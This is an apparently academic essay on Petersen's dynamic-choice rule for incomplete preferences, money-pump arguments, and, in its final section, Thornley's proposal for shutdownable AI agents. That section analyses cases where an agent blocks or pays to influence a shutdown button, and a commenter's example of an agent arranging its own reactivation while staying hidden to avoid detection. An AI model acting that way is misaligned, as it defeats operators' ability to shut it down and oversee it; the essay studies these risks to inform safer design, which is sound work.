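The opening example is Petersen's Example 6. The new tree contains A and B, and condition (i) permits both. The grand tree contains A+, A and B, and strong maximality excludes A because Kay prefers A+ to it. B therefore outranks A, and Kay has to keep the course although she has no preference between A and B. Petersen calls this case "Trammelled."

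Without condition (ii), the gap between A and B would remain, but Kay could end up with six days at the beach after turning down seven. The case has the same structure as the souring tree, except that she couldn't foresee the second step when she took the first.

The grand tree leaves out what the agent learns about end points it has passed up. Suppose Kay hears that people who booked A+ could later exchange it for a longer course, B+. Petersen ignores such options because the agent can no longer reach them and including them could leave the rule permitting nothing. On the reading of "more choiceworthy" used here, including them would cause a different problem, because B and A would both count as dominated in the grand tree. Neither would outrank the other, so Kay could take A after all.

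### Why the agent's preferences now have to be transitive

In known trees, DSM protects any Suzumura consistent agent from sure losses. Petersen's Example 5 shows that this is no longer true when the tree can grow. The agent in the example could be the teacher who ranks Dora above Emil and Emil above Fay but has no preference between Dora and Fay.

She thinks that only Dora and Fay are eligible for a prize, and gives it to Fay. Then she learns that Emil is eligible too. She can move the prize from Fay to Emil, but it is too late to give it to Dora. She ranks Emil above Fay, so she moves it, and ends up with a winner she ranks below Dora.

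If she had known about Emil, DSM would have excluded Fay at the start. If her preferences had been complete and transitive, she wouldn't have needed to know about him, since every completion of her preferences ranks Dora above Fay. So the loss comes from both the form of her preferences and her ignorance. Petersen's formal definition of opportunism under awareness growth doesn't quite capture the case, because it counts a failure only if a strongly maximal prospect of the grand tree is available after the discovery, and Dora isn't available by then. But he says in a note that the example is a violation, because the discovery brought nothing better than what the agent could already have had.

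He therefore assumes transitive preferences from this point on. This leaves out many of the agents for whom Bradley designed strong maximality.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, Global-DSM prevents such losses. One version of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* states this as a proposition, but the proof uses set expansion, which Kay's choices violate. We can prove the result for the grand tree without set expansion, as long as the agent can keep what it has.

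1. Suppose Kay holds x, and prefers nothing in the tree she knew about to x. She discovers a finite set N of options, which includes x.
2. If she prefers nothing in N to x, then x is undominated in the grand tree.
3. If she does prefer something in N to x, let z be one such option to which she prefers nothing else in N. If she preferred anything in the old tree to z, then by transitivity she would also prefer it to x, which contradicts step 1. So z is undominated in the grand tree.
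4. Either way, at least one option on offer is undominated in the grand tree. Condition (ii) then excludes every option that isn't.

Step 3 fails for the teacher. She holds Fay and discovers Emil. She ranks Dora above Emil but not above Fay.

The same argument applies to each further discovery, with the latest grand tree in place of the old tree. So the exact rule for known trees still holds, and Kay may head for a prospect if it is on offer and she prefers nothing she has met so far to it, counting everything in the grand tree as met. If the travel agent cancelled her course and left her a choice between A and the five-day holiday (A−), she might end up with something worse than A+, but complete preferences wouldn't protect her from a cancellation either.

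### What stays open however the tree grows

Petersen's Proposition 8 shows that Global-DSM permits all the available prospects if they are mutually incomparable and there is nothing at all that the agent strictly prefers to any of them.

Suppose it excluded one of them, x. Condition (i) can't exclude x, because nothing else on offer is comparable with x. So condition (ii) must exclude it, which means that x wasn't strongly maximal in the grand tree. Since preferences are transitive, the agent must strictly prefer something in the grand tree to x, contrary to the assumption.

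Petersen counts comparability classes to find how many prospects meet this condition. In the earlier example with nine prospects, Kay has three classes: the holidays, the courses and the walking tours (C+, C and C−).

The best prospect in a class always meets the condition. Kay prefers nothing in that class to it and can't compare it with anything outside the class, so no discovery among the nine can produce something better. It follows that if preference and comparability are both transitive, the number of prospects among which the agent's choice is guaranteed to stay free is at least the number of comparability classes (Proposition 9). In any particular choice where k of these class-best prospects are on offer, the agent may choose among at least k prospects (Corollary 2).

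We can follow Kay through three discoveries. At each one she can keep what she has.

| Stage | On offer | Undominated so far | Permissible | Kay takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A, B | A, B | A, B | B |
| First discovery | B, A−, C | A, B, C | B, C | C |
| Second discovery | C, B−, A+ | A+, B, C | A+, C | C |
| Third discovery | C, A+, B+, C+ | A+, B+, C+ | A+, B+, C+ | any of the three |

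At the first discovery, DSM settles the gap between B and A− in favour of B, because Kay has already passed up A. At the second, it settles the gap between C and B− in favour of C, because she has already had B. At the third, all three class-best prospects are on offer and she can choose freely among them. If a later discovery offers the same three again, she can still choose any of them.

Some gaps that were open at the start have now closed. At first Kay could take either A or B, but after the third discovery neither is permissible. This can't happen in a known tree, where a prospect that is permissible at the start stays permissible while it is available. The order of the discoveries affects when each gap closes, but which prospects end up undominated depends only on which ones she has discovered.

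Petersen describes the process in general terms by giving each prospect two labels, one for its kind and one for how good it is of that kind, and assumes that only prospects of the same kind are comparable. If we take the best prospect of each kind, the choice among them will always remain arbitrary.

### How many gaps can close

The summary of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes the amount of completion as "permanently bounded above by the number of mutually incomparable options". The proof doesn't support this wording, because it gives a minimum number of prospects that stay open, not a maximum number of gaps that close.

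Kay has three comparability classes, but a series of discoveries can make her settle 12 gaps, each by a mandatory refusal. Suppose she has met A+, B+ and C+ and holds A+. She later discovers B, B−, C and C− in turn, and has to refuse each one. Then she gets another chance at B+ and takes it. Now she has to refuse A, A−, C and C−. If she later moves to C+, she has to refuse A, A−, B and B−.

By then only the three gaps among the class-best prospects are still open, as in the known tree with the same nine prospects. Since those three can't close, subtracting them from the total number of gaps gives an upper limit on how many can close, but this limit rises with the number of prospects in each class.

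The result rules out full completion, in which every gap disappears. The abstract of Petersen's 2024 Oxford talk claims an upper bound on how far the rule can make behaviour fit a complete ranking. This is correct if it means that some gaps must always remain, but it would be wrong to infer that only a few can close.

### Offers below the best of each kind

The guarantee applies only to choices that offer at least two class-best prospects, and Kay may never face such a choice again. Suppose she chooses A+ when B+ and C+ are also available, and later discovers only lesser courses and tours. She will have to keep A+ every time. An observer who started watching after her first choice would see her refuse every course and tour she was offered, just as someone who ranked A+ above all of them would.

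In the comments under his post, Petersen describes the result more strongly. He writes that if X and Y are two of the options that stay open, the agent "will always be able to choose either one". Kay could choose B+ if somebody offered it to her, but the result doesn't ensure that anybody will.

In other situations, Kay has more freedom than the guarantee implies. If A and B are the best options she has met so far in their classes, she may choose between them, although neither is the best in its class overall. The exact rule implies a more informative guarantee, that at any point she may choose any option on offer that is the best she has met so far in its class.

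This version also works for classes with no best member. If Kay always prefers one more day at the beach, no holiday is best, but after any finite number of discoveries she has seen only finitely many holidays, so one of them is the longest so far. Petersen's result, by contrast, guarantees her nothing about that class. One version of his proof explicitly allows infinite classes, but it assumes that the choice rule always permits at least one option, which can fail for an infinite set.

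If she then discovers a longer trip, the guarantee may shift to a different pair of prospects. Suppose she holds B and has the option of A, and the gap between them is open. When A+ also appears, DSM excludes A, and the open gap is now between A+ and B. So a discovery that closes one gap can open another between the same two kinds of trip. Her choice is restricted for longer if the best prospect of a kind appears once and only worse ones appear afterwards.

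### When a large enough bonus bridges the gap

Petersen's count requires comparability to be transitive. He mentions in a note that this is not in general equivalent to transitive preference, but doesn't discuss how demanding the requirement is.

Suppose Kay can't compare the six-day holiday with the painting course, but would prefer the holiday plus a million pounds to the course. She can compare the holiday alone with the holiday plus the money, and the holiday plus the money with the course. If comparability were transitive, she could also compare the holiday alone with the course. So assuming that comparability is transitive rules out any gap that a large enough improvement would remove. Gustafsson requires only that a gap persist through some improvements or worsenings, and many ordinary gaps probably don't persist through all of them.

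When comparability isn't transitive, we can't divide the prospects into classes of the required kind. If we grouped all prospects connected by a chain of comparisons, Kay's holidays and courses would form a single group, and guaranteeing one open prospect per group would leave no gap open. Proposition 8 still holds, since it requires only transitive preferences, but there may be no pair to which it applies.

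Suppose Kay prefers more money to less when the trip is the same, but prefers a holiday to a course, or a course to a holiday, only if it comes with at least a million pounds more. These preferences are transitive. If the best holiday and the best course she has met are both on offer, and the money that comes with them differs by less than a million pounds, she may choose either.

- At first the holiday and the course both come with no money, and the gap is open.
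- She then discovers a holiday with a million pounds. She has to take it, and the gap has closed.
- Later she discovers a course with half a million. The difference is now only half a million, so she may take either, and there is an open gap between holidays and courses again.

How long a gap lasts therefore depends on whether both kinds of option keep improving. If better and better holidays keep turning up while the courses stay the same, DSM will eventually require Kay to take a holiday.

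Comparability is also not transitive for many agents that rank options on several dimensions. Suppose Kay scores each trip from 0 to 2 for rest and from 0 to 2 for learning, and prefers one trip to another only if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the other. There are nine possible trips and nine preferential gaps, such as the gap between a trip that scores 2 for rest and 0 for learning and one that scores 0 for rest and 2 for learning. She prefers a trip that scores 2 on both to all the others, so if she discovers it, it becomes mandatory and all nine gaps close.

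If she has met every trip except that one, two are undominated, one scoring 2 and 1 and the other scoring 1 and 2, and the gap between them is open. So an agent like this can keep some of its gaps, but no minimum holds under every possible discovery.

Wentworth's committee of subagents ranks options in this way, because it prefers a switch only if some member benefits and none loses. Petersen's count can still apply if the members disagree about holidays and courses however good the options are, but not if some holiday could be good enough to satisfy everyone.

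### Carrying the results back to known trees

Petersen suggests that readers who doubt his conceptual argument about known trees can apply these results to such trees too. He says that if Global-DSM leaves a choice open after awareness growth, DSM will leave it open when the agent knows the tree from the start.

This is right for agents with transitive preferences. If we told Kay about every discovery in advance, her known tree would be the grand tree. At any point she reached by permissible steps, both rules would permit exactly the available prospects that are undominated in that tree.

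However, the transfer adds little to what we already know about these trees. The exact rule identifies every gap that stays open, while Petersen's count gives only a minimum number of open prospects. The exact rule also doesn't require comparability to be transitive.

The results are more useful as a reply to a sceptic who compares Kay's situation with a fresh choice rather than with the start of the tree. The proof of Proposition 8 doesn't appeal to any plan that the agent accepted at the outset. It shows that Kay may choose freely among A+, B+ and C+, as she could in a fresh choice, so the sceptic should agree that these gaps are open.

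The same sceptic can also use Example 6 against Petersen's treatment of known trees. Petersen denies that the agent in his Example 2, which knows the whole tree, has been trammelled. He says that the agent in Example 6 has been trammelled, although it makes the same choices with the same preferences. He distinguishes them because the agent in Example 2 had ruled out A in advance, but the sceptic doesn't accept that part of the argument.

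## Whether passed-up options may settle a present choice

If Kay's only options were ever the six-day holiday (A) and the painting course (B), she may take either. If she reaches the same choice by turning down the seven-day holiday (A+), DSM requires her to take the course. If she reaches it by turning down a longer course (B+), DSM requires her to take the six-day holiday. Her preferences and her remaining options are the same in all three cases.

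DSM therefore violates what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether it is rational to choose an option depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach.

### Hammond's argument for complete preferences

The economist Peter Hammond based an argument for complete preferences on a closely related idea in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). His *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) restates the argument in terms of regret and borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A customer is about to pay $2,134.56 for a car and feels like adding a radio, for a total of $2,228.41. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay another $93.85 to put a radio in it, and he concludes that he was making a mistake. Whether the radio is worth the money to him does not depend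 on how he came to face the choice.

Hammond's full argument covers chance events and leads to expected utility theory. For trees without chance, it has three main premises.

- **Every finite tree counts.** The agent's way of choosing has to cover any finite tree we can build from the possible outcomes.
- **Consistency in subtrees.** What the agent may do from some point on is the same whether that point lies inside a larger tree or is the start of a smaller one.
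- **Only consequences matter.** The outcomes the agent may end up with depend on which outcomes are available, and not on how the tree arranges them.

The last premise lets us write C(F) for the outcomes the agent may end up with when the available outcomes are F. Hammond also assumes that C(F) is never empty. If the agent can decline to choose, we count declining as another option.

Now let G be a subset of F. Suppose the agent faces a tree in which it can either take an option outside G or move on to a choice among the members of G. If C(F) contains any member of G, the agent may move on. By consistency in subtrees, it may then take exactly the members of C(G). So C(G) = C(F) ∩ G whenever C(F) and G overlap.

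Let x ≿ y mean that the agent may take x when only x and y are available. This relation is complete, because the agent may always take at least one of the two. It is also transitive. Suppose x ≿ y and y ≿ z, and let the agent choose from all three. If it may take z, the equation for y and z implies that it may also take y. If it may take y, the equation for x and y implies that it may also take x. So it may take x in any case, and the equation for x and z gives x ≿ z.

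Hammond counts an agent as indifferent whenever it may take either of two options, so completeness follows from his definition. By this definition, Kay is indifferent between A and B and between A+ and B, but she prefers A+ to A. Transitivity rules out these preferences, because A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B would require A+ ≻ B. Hammond concludes that preferences with incomparable outcomes fail his test of rationality.

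DSM violates consistency in subtrees but satisfies the other two premises. In the tree where Kay takes A+ or moves on to a choice between A and B, the three prospects are the same as in a single list, from which she may take A+ or B. If only consequences matter, she may end up with the same two prospects in the tree, and DSM gives this result. But consistency in subtrees requires that once she has moved on, she may take either A or B, whereas DSM does not permit A.

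| How Kay chooses | Same outcomes however the tree is arranged | Same permissions whenever the same options remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximality, applied afresh at each choice | no | yes |
| DSM | yes | no |
| One fixed completion | yes | yes |

If Kay keeps her gaps and lets them guide her choices, she has to give up something in the table. If she applies maximality afresh at each choice, she respects separability but may turn down seven days at the beach and end up with six.

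Kay might try describing the outcomes more finely. If a six-day holiday after turning down seven days is a different outcome from a six-day holiday on its own, then her two choices between A and B don't offer the same outcomes. But this gives up the premise that every finite tree counts, because the new outcome can't appear in a tree without A+. Gustafsson also restricts such descriptions by treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Abraham may reasonably care about the damaged trust with his son, but it is harder to see why Kay should care about a longer holiday she has already turned down.

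### A money pump that compels the loss

In his argument, Hammond doesn't identify any harm to an agent with preference gaps. Gustafsson tries to show that such an agent can be rationally required to take a loss. In his decision tree, the Precaution Money Pump, Kay holds the six-day holiday and has four choices.

1. She takes the five-day holiday (A−) or moves on.
2. She takes a four-day holiday (A−−) or moves on.
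3. She takes the course (B) or moves on.
4. She keeps the six-day holiday (A) or takes a slightly shorter course (B−).

Suppose she can't rank any of the holidays against either course. If she moved on three times and then chose A, she would keep her six days and lose nothing. Gustafsson argues that she is instead rationally required to take A− immediately.

Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle of precaution, which he derives from the souring tree. Swapping A for B and then B for A− is an irrational series of choices, since Kay could have kept A. If her preferences are not irrational, at least one of the swaps must be. By separability it can't be the second, because she has no preference between B and A−, so it must be the first. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if Kay would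 have gone on to keep B.

We can work backwards through the four choices. At the fourth, separability allows Kay to take either A or B−. At the third, moving on might leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and can't get her anything she prefers to B. Precaution therefore requires her to take B. At the second, she is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and may take either. At the first, moving on might leave her with A−− and can't get her anything she prefers to A−, so she must take A−. If small differences in money don't remove her gaps, Gustafsson can extend the tree so that she has to pay a large sum at the start.

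Under DSM, Kay avoids a loss in the same tree. A and B are the only undominated prospects, so she has to turn down A− and A−−. She may take B at the third choice. If she doesn't, she has to keep A at the fourth, because B− is worse than B, which she passed up.

The money pump therefore can't refute DSM unless we already accept separability. Gustafsson says much the same in a forum reply to someone who had proposed a similar policy. He explains that his case combines a money pump that relies on separability with a defence of separability, and that the defence is what rules out the policy.

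The precaution principle is also odd in that it requires Kay to give up a day at the start even if she is certain that she would keep A at the fourth choice, because Gustafsson's derivation makes no assumption about what she expects. If she ignores the principle, she keeps all six days without ever acting against a preference. Gustafsson considers a similar objection, that an agent may be certain it will follow some tie-breaking rule. He replies that this would block his argument only if departing from the rule later were irrational, and under separability it is not.

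### Six accounts of resolute choice

To defend separability, Gustafsson considers six accounts of resolute choice, in which the agent adopts a plan and keeps to it. Most of his objections don't apply to DSM.

| Account | His main objection | Does it apply to DSM? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the plan even if you prefer not to | Acting against your overall preference is irrational | No, because DSM never requires this |
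| Change your preferences to fit the plan | If you have to replace your preferences to be safe, the original ones still look irrational | No, because Kay's preferences stay the same |
| Become unable to leave the plan | You are still able to leave it, and a binding commitment would be an extra option in the tree | No, because Kay can break the rule |
| Have a second-order preference for steadfastness | This preference belongs among your overall preferences | No, because DSM doesn't use one |
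| Treat keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Caring about this for its own sake is irrational | No, because Kay ranks only the trips |
| Keep to the plan unless you prefer to leave it | Nothing makes it irrational to leave | Yes |

Gustafsson calls the last account the Conservative Approach. He grants that it never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, and that it would block his money pump for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it. DSM is slightly more permissive. If Kay plans to keep A in the four-choice tree, the Conservative Approach requires her to continue to the end, while DSM lets her change her mind and stop at B. But both forbid her to take B− at the fourth choice.

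Gustafsson thinks this prohibition has no basis. Kay rejected the plan leading to B− only because she could have had B. By the fourth choice she can no longer get B, so she no longer has that reason to avoid B−. Taking B− would make her look foolish for having turned down B, but he thinks it wouldn't make her irrational now.

The forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that separability in effect assumes an agent with no memory. Gustafsson denies in forum comments that his case depends on poor memory. An agent in the souring tree may remember A perfectly and still have no reason to rule out A−, because it can no longer get anything better.

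### Permitting and requiring

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends condition (b) on the grounds that it only breaks ties. This answers the charge that DSM makes Kay do something she disprefers, but it doesn't explain why she would be wrong to break the tie the other way.

Yan (2022), in *Seeming incomparability and rational choice*, presents the problem as a conflict between three plausible principles. In simplified form, they are:

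- **Money pumps.** It is less rational to make a series of choices that you know will end in a worse outcome than another available series would, than to make one that you don't know to be worse than any other.
- **Sequences.** If one series of choices is more rational than another, the difference must come from the individual choices.
- **Available options.** If one option is more rational than another, some difference between the options now available must favour it.

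The conflict appears when we compare two trees. In the first, Kay chooses between A+ and B, and if she takes B, she may then swap it for A. In the second, she chooses between A and B+, and if she takes A, she may then swap it for B. Under the principle about money pumps, she does better to refuse the swap in both trees. By the principle about sequences, keeping B must then be the more rational choice in the first tree, and keeping A in the second. The principle about available options would then require a difference between A and B that favours B and another that favours A, which is impossible.

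DSM avoids the contradiction by giving up the principle about available options. Yan keeps that principle and rejects the one about money pumps, arguing that an agent with incomparable options can money-pump itself without being any less rational.

One of Yan's arguments is that DSM's reasoning commits the sunk cost fallacy. Somebody who has paid for half a canal shouldn't treat that expense as a reason to finish it. Yan recognises that Kay's case is different, because refusing A− doesn't leave her with anything worse than she could still get. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, the builder may let the work already done decide, but may also walk away. Yan thinks a rule that required finishing would be too strong.

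Yan also compares one agent at two times with two people. Suppose two parents with the same preferences are choosing a trip for their child. The first picks A or B. The second either keeps that choice or swaps it, A for B− or B for A−. Whatever one parent does, the other can't get an outcome they both prefer just by choosing differently. Yan concludes that neither parent is irrational if the child ends up with A−, and that the same goes for Kay if she makes both choices herself.

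But the parents could prevent this by agreeing in advance that the second will never swap. Neither would have to act against a preference, and the child would always get A or B. Kay can adopt DSM for the same reason. Yan assumes that the agent can't make such a commitment.

So Yan objects to requiring agents to consult past options, not to their doing so. Gustafsson makes a similar distinction when he says that the Conservative Approach violates separability only as a requirement of rationality. Petersen's theorems describe what happens to an agent that follows DSM, whether or not rationality requires the agent to follow it. If Yan is right, Kay would not be irrational to take A− at the end of the souring tree, but she would no longer be following the rule that protects her.

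Gustafsson also argues that a wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify such a policy, because an agent can avoid them by having complete preferences. This is correct, but that wish can't by itself justify completing one's preferences either, because Kay can avoid money pumps with DSM. To decide between the two, we need some independent reason to value separability or to keep the gaps in one's preferences.

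### Plans when preferences don't decide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice (revised May 2025) reports that Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen all think adopting a plan can change what it is later rational to do, but calls it "a big if" whether they are on the right track.

Much of the disagreement concerns plans that go against the agent's preferences when the time comes to act. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that causes a day of painful illness. The money arrives before the time to drink. Gauthier and McClennen think someone who did well to adopt the plan should then drink the toxin. Many people find this absurd. According to the encyclopedia, Bratman has moved away from the view that rationality requires acting against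 current preferences, and now suggests there may be rational pressure to change the preferences instead.

DSM doesn't depend on how we answer this puzzle. Once the money has arrived, condition (a) requires the agent not to drink the toxin, since it prefers not to be ill. Defending DSM as a requirement would need only the weaker claim that the past can matter when present preferences allow more than one option. Bratman's general pressure to stick to plans would support this claim in Abraham's case, though Yan and Gustafsson would still ask where that pressure comes from.

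Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are so central. As the entry describes their view, somebody who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web doesn't have to stop surfing at a planned moment, as long as they stop in time to finish the memo. A naive agent using DSM can similarly change its mind, as long as it ends up with an undominated prospect.

### What the agent has to remember

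The agent can apply condition (b) only if she has some record of the past. In a known tree, a list of the prospects that were undominated at the start is enough. If the tree can grow and her prospects fall into comparability classes without ties, she needs to remember only the best prospect she has met in each class, so with three classes she needs at most three entries, however many offers she has had.

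She could also remember only the prospect she is heading for. Suppose she swaps A for B in the souring tree, intending to keep B, and then forgets that A was available. If she sticks to her plan unless she prefers something else, she will refuse A−. She is as safe as she would be with a full record, but she has less freedom, because she can't tell which changes of plan are safe.

If she forgets both the past options and the plan, only condition (a) still constrains her. Suppose she tosses a coin whenever that condition allows two options. In the souring tree, she ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A− a quarter of the time. If she knew she would forget, she could avoid the risk of ending up with A− by keeping A.

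In other trees, this precaution isn't available. Suppose Kay faces the parents' two choices by herself. She first takes A or B, and may then swap A for B− or B for A−. Condition (a) allows both options at the second choice, whichever she took first. If she tosses a coin there, half the time she ends up with something worse than she could have had. With a record or a plan, she always keeps what she took.

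The losses can also accumulate. Kay might be offered a series of swaps that alternate between courses and holidays, with each holiday a day shorter than the last and each course a week shorter. If she can't rank any holiday against any course and doesn't remember the earlier swaps, she may accept every offer. Ten swaps would take her from a six-day holiday to a one-day holiday. If she followed DSM and kept a record of the options she had passed up, she would stop at the original holiday or the first course.

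An agent without memory can still protect itself by following one fixed completion of its preferences, but it then no longer chooses freely between options that its own preferences leave unranked. A habit of keeping whatever she has would protect Kay in the parents' tree, but it wouldn't help her if she turned down A+ and then had to choose between A and B, because she would have neither yet.

A false record of past choices can be worse than no record. Suppose Kay has turned down A+ and now has to choose between A and B, but her notes say that she turned down B+. Condition (b) then excludes B, so she has to take A, the six-day holiday, when she could have had seven days. Without notes, she could have taken B, the course. Somebody who altered her notes could therefore force a loss on her even if she applied the rule perfectly. Petersen's theorems don't cover this case, because although some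 allow for an agent that doesn't know what lies ahead, none allows for one that is mistaken about what it has passed up.

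## Whether the open gaps are those a shutdownable agent needs

Petersen's theorems guarantee that an agent using DSM can keep some preferential gaps. But Thornley's shutdown proposal requires particular gaps to stay open and to keep the agent from interfering with the shutdown button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the three conditions that Thornley wants an artificial agent to meet. The agent shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, it doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. So the agent should rank the outcomes in which somebody presses the button against each other, and do the same for those in which nobody does, but give up nothing to move from one group to the other.

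We can reuse the letters from Kay's example. Let A be an outcome in which nobody presses the button and B one in which somebody does. The agent ends up with two coins in each. A plus sign means one more coin and a minus sign one fewer, after subtracting anything the agent has spent. The agent prefers more coins among A-outcomes and among B-outcomes, and has a preferential gap between any A-outcome and any B-outcome.

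### What the behaviour reveals

Wentworth argues that the behaviour we want from a shutdownable agent already implies a gap in its revealed preferences. Suppose the agent has A and could get B+ by arranging for somebody to press the button, but declines. In a separate situation, it has B and could get A+ by preventing the press, but again declines. If its preferences were complete, these refusals would mean A ≿ B+ and B ≿ A+. Since it prefers more coins within each group, this would give A ≿ B+ ≻ B ≿ A+ ≻ A, which is a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking fits both refusals.

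Wentworth adds that the opportunities to switch have to connect enough different pairs of outcomes. This matters because an agent with complete preferences can also refuse some switches. It could be indifferent between A and B, between A+ and B+, and between A− and B−, and so refuse to pay a coin just to switch within any of these pairs. But it would pay to switch to a better deal, so only a refusal of better deals reveals a gap.

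The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't care how the button gets pressed. If it dislikes interfering with the button, then getting B+ by interfering is a different outcome from getting B+ because somebody else pressed the button, and the cycle disappears. Thornley's theorem about why the shutdown problem is hard makes the same assumption, and Thorstad notes that some natural responses involve denying it. Thornley prefers not to rely on an aversion to interfering because he thinks it would be hard to train. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human judgements. For example, avoiding early shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't.

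The cycle requires both refusals. Thorstad's version of the problem drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, since he doesn't assume that causing it would be bad if the agent's actions were about to lead to catastrophe. That leaves only B ≿ A+, which is consistent with a complete ranking that puts every B-outcome above every A-outcome. An agent with this ranking would always try to get somebody to press the button, so it would be little use for anything else.

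Petersen thinks Wentworth's argument is roughly right. He restates it using Thornley's theorems: if a useful agent with complete preferences can't be shutdownable, then a useful shutdownable agent must have incomplete preferences.

Wentworth then raises what he calls his main crux, which is whether a capable DSM agent in a realistic environment would still have a gap in its revealed preferences. If repeated choice removes the gap, such an agent can't behave as the shutdown proposal requires. If the gap remains without artificial limits on the agent's abilities or the richness of its environment, the main obstacle to the proposal is gone.

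Under the exact rule for known trees, whether the agent's behaviour can reveal the gap depends on which outcomes share a tree. If one tree contains only A and B+, and another contains only B and A+, DSM lets the agent decline both switches, which can reveal the gap. But if one tree contains all four outcomes, A and B are dominated and the agent has to end up with A+ or B+. A complete ranking with those two tied at the top would permit the same choices. The richer the environment, the fewer opportunities the agent has to show that it would refuse an improved version of the other option.

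Wentworth also points out that giving the agent a different choice rule doesn't settle the matter. We ordinarily infer that an agent prefers one outcome to another if it will spend resources to get it. The preferences we infer this way must have gaps in the right places, whatever rule the agent really uses. We therefore need to know when DSM lets the agent spend resources on the button.

### Paying to switch

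Suppose the agent has A and can pay a coin to have somebody press the button, leaving it with B−. It has no preference between A and B−, and the decision tree contains no other options. Both are undominated, so DSM permits the payment but doesn't require it. The shutdown proposal requires the agent to refuse.

The number of coins spent makes no difference if the gap persists however much worse one side becomes, as Thornley's proposal requires. An agent with a million coins could spend them all on the button, provided the tree contained no cheaper way to get the same result.

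Other options in the tree change what DSM permits:

| The agent has A and can | DSM permits |
| --- | --- |
| pay a coin for B− | A or B− |
| pay a coin for B−, or switch to B for nothing | A or B |
| pay a coin for B−, or get A+ without touching the button | A+ or B− |
| give up A, then take A− or pay a coin for B− | A or B− at first, and only B− after giving up A |

In the second case, DSM forbids the agent from wasting a coin but lets it have the button pressed. In the third, DSM requires the agent to improve on A but allows it to pay to have the button pressed instead.

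The last case is the souring tree, modified so that getting B− requires spending resources on the button. After giving up A, the agent could take A− without touching the button, but condition (b) rules this out, so the agent has to spend the resources to get B−. The same is true if it gave up A by mistake. Here DSM requires the agent to spend resources on the button rather than just allowing it to.

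An agent that avoids the loss in the souring tree reliably takes B over A−. In a reply to Wentworth, Thornley left open whether it would also spend resources to get from A− to B, as an agent with a real preference would. Under DSM, it will if it has already passed up A and the only route to B costs something.

DSM prevents the agent from paying to switch back and forth. If it pays a coin for B− and could then pay another to return to an A-outcome, it has to refuse the second trade, because the result would be worse than the A it started with.

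A tie-breaking rule would help. Thornley mentions one under which an agent keeps what it has whenever that is permissible. In the first two cases in the table, the agent would keep A. In the fourth, it would keep A at the first choice and would reach the second only by mistake. The third case is harder because A is no longer permissible and the rule doesn't determine whether the agent picks A+ or B−. We could tell the agent to prefer routes that leave the button alone, but DSM doesn't include that instruction.

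Wentworth's objection about time zero, applied to the shutdown button, is that a DSM agent might settle on one result and prevent its operators from changing it. Petersen agreed that having several permissible options is not enough to make an agent shutdownable. For the rest of what shutdownability requires, he relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal, chiefly Timestep Near-Dominance and Stochastic Near-Dominance. Timestep Near-Dominance roughly requires that the agent not mind shifting probability between courses of events with different shutdown times.

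Petersen cares about permissibility because the first of these conditions needs preferential gaps. If A were the only permissible outcome, the agent would object to any shift of probability away from A, but if B is also permissible, it doesn't mind which it gets or what the odds are. Petersen uses free choice between options as a test for such gaps, not as a description of how a finished agent should treat the button. When he wrote this, he had not yet formally characterised an agent that satisfied both DSM and Thornley's conditions.

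These conditions have an effect only when chance is involved. Thornley later accepts that an agent with the gaps he wants would choose at random between a short course of events and a long one if it were certain of both lengths, even if the long one involved resisting shutdown. He replies that competent agents won't face such choices, because they will always give some probability to each possible shutdown time, whatever they do. If he is right, no deployed agent will face the known, chance-free trees in which DSM permits paying for the button, but we can then also learn little from those trees about how a deployed agent would treat the button.

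### A first step that the agent has to take

The tie-breaking rule doesn't help in a tree that a commenter described to Petersen as the reverse of his Example 2. In this tree, the agent starts with A, can trade it for B, and can then trade B for A+. DSM requires the first trade, even though the agent has no preference between A and B.

In the shutdown case, this means the agent has to get somebody to press the button. The commenter's example is an agent that arranges for something to reactivate it in more favourable circumstances, then stays inactive for a while to avoid detection. The hope behind the shutdown proposal was that an agent would try to improve its position only within its current group of outcomes. Here the agent enters the other group in order to reach a better outcome in its own.

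The commenter presents this as a dilemma. If the agent refuses the first trade, it passes up a sure gain, since it could have had A+ instead of A. If it accepts, it acts to influence the button. Any agent that looks ahead and avoids sure losses faces the same choice, so the objection isn't specific to DSM.

Petersen replied that A+ and B both remain permissible, so the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. The commenter responded that the first step is still forced, and Petersen didn't answer.

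His reply is correct about the end points, but it doesn't answer the objection. Thornley's second condition concerns what the agent does to the button, and DSM requires an action that affects it. If we wanted the agent to avoid that action, it doesn't help much that the agent could then stop at B.

The commenter suggested combining DSM with a rule that settles ties by the agent's starting point. An agent that started with A would aim for A+, and one that started with B would keep B. But the first agent would still take any intermediate steps that led to the best outcome in its own group, including steps that prevented somebody from pressing the button.

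How much damage this does depends on how we group outcomes. Suppose somebody is about to press the button. The agent can let them and end up with two coins, or block them. If it blocks them, it can keep running with two coins, or earn a third coin and then let them press the button.

If all we record is whether somebody eventually presses the button, the outcomes are B, A and B+. B+ is better than B, so DSM requires the agent to block the first attempt. But Thornley proposes sorting courses of events by when shutdown happens. Early shutdown, late shutdown and no shutdown then belong to three different groups, and the agent has no preference between any two of them, so all three are undominated. DSM still allows the agent to block the first attempt but no longer requires it to.

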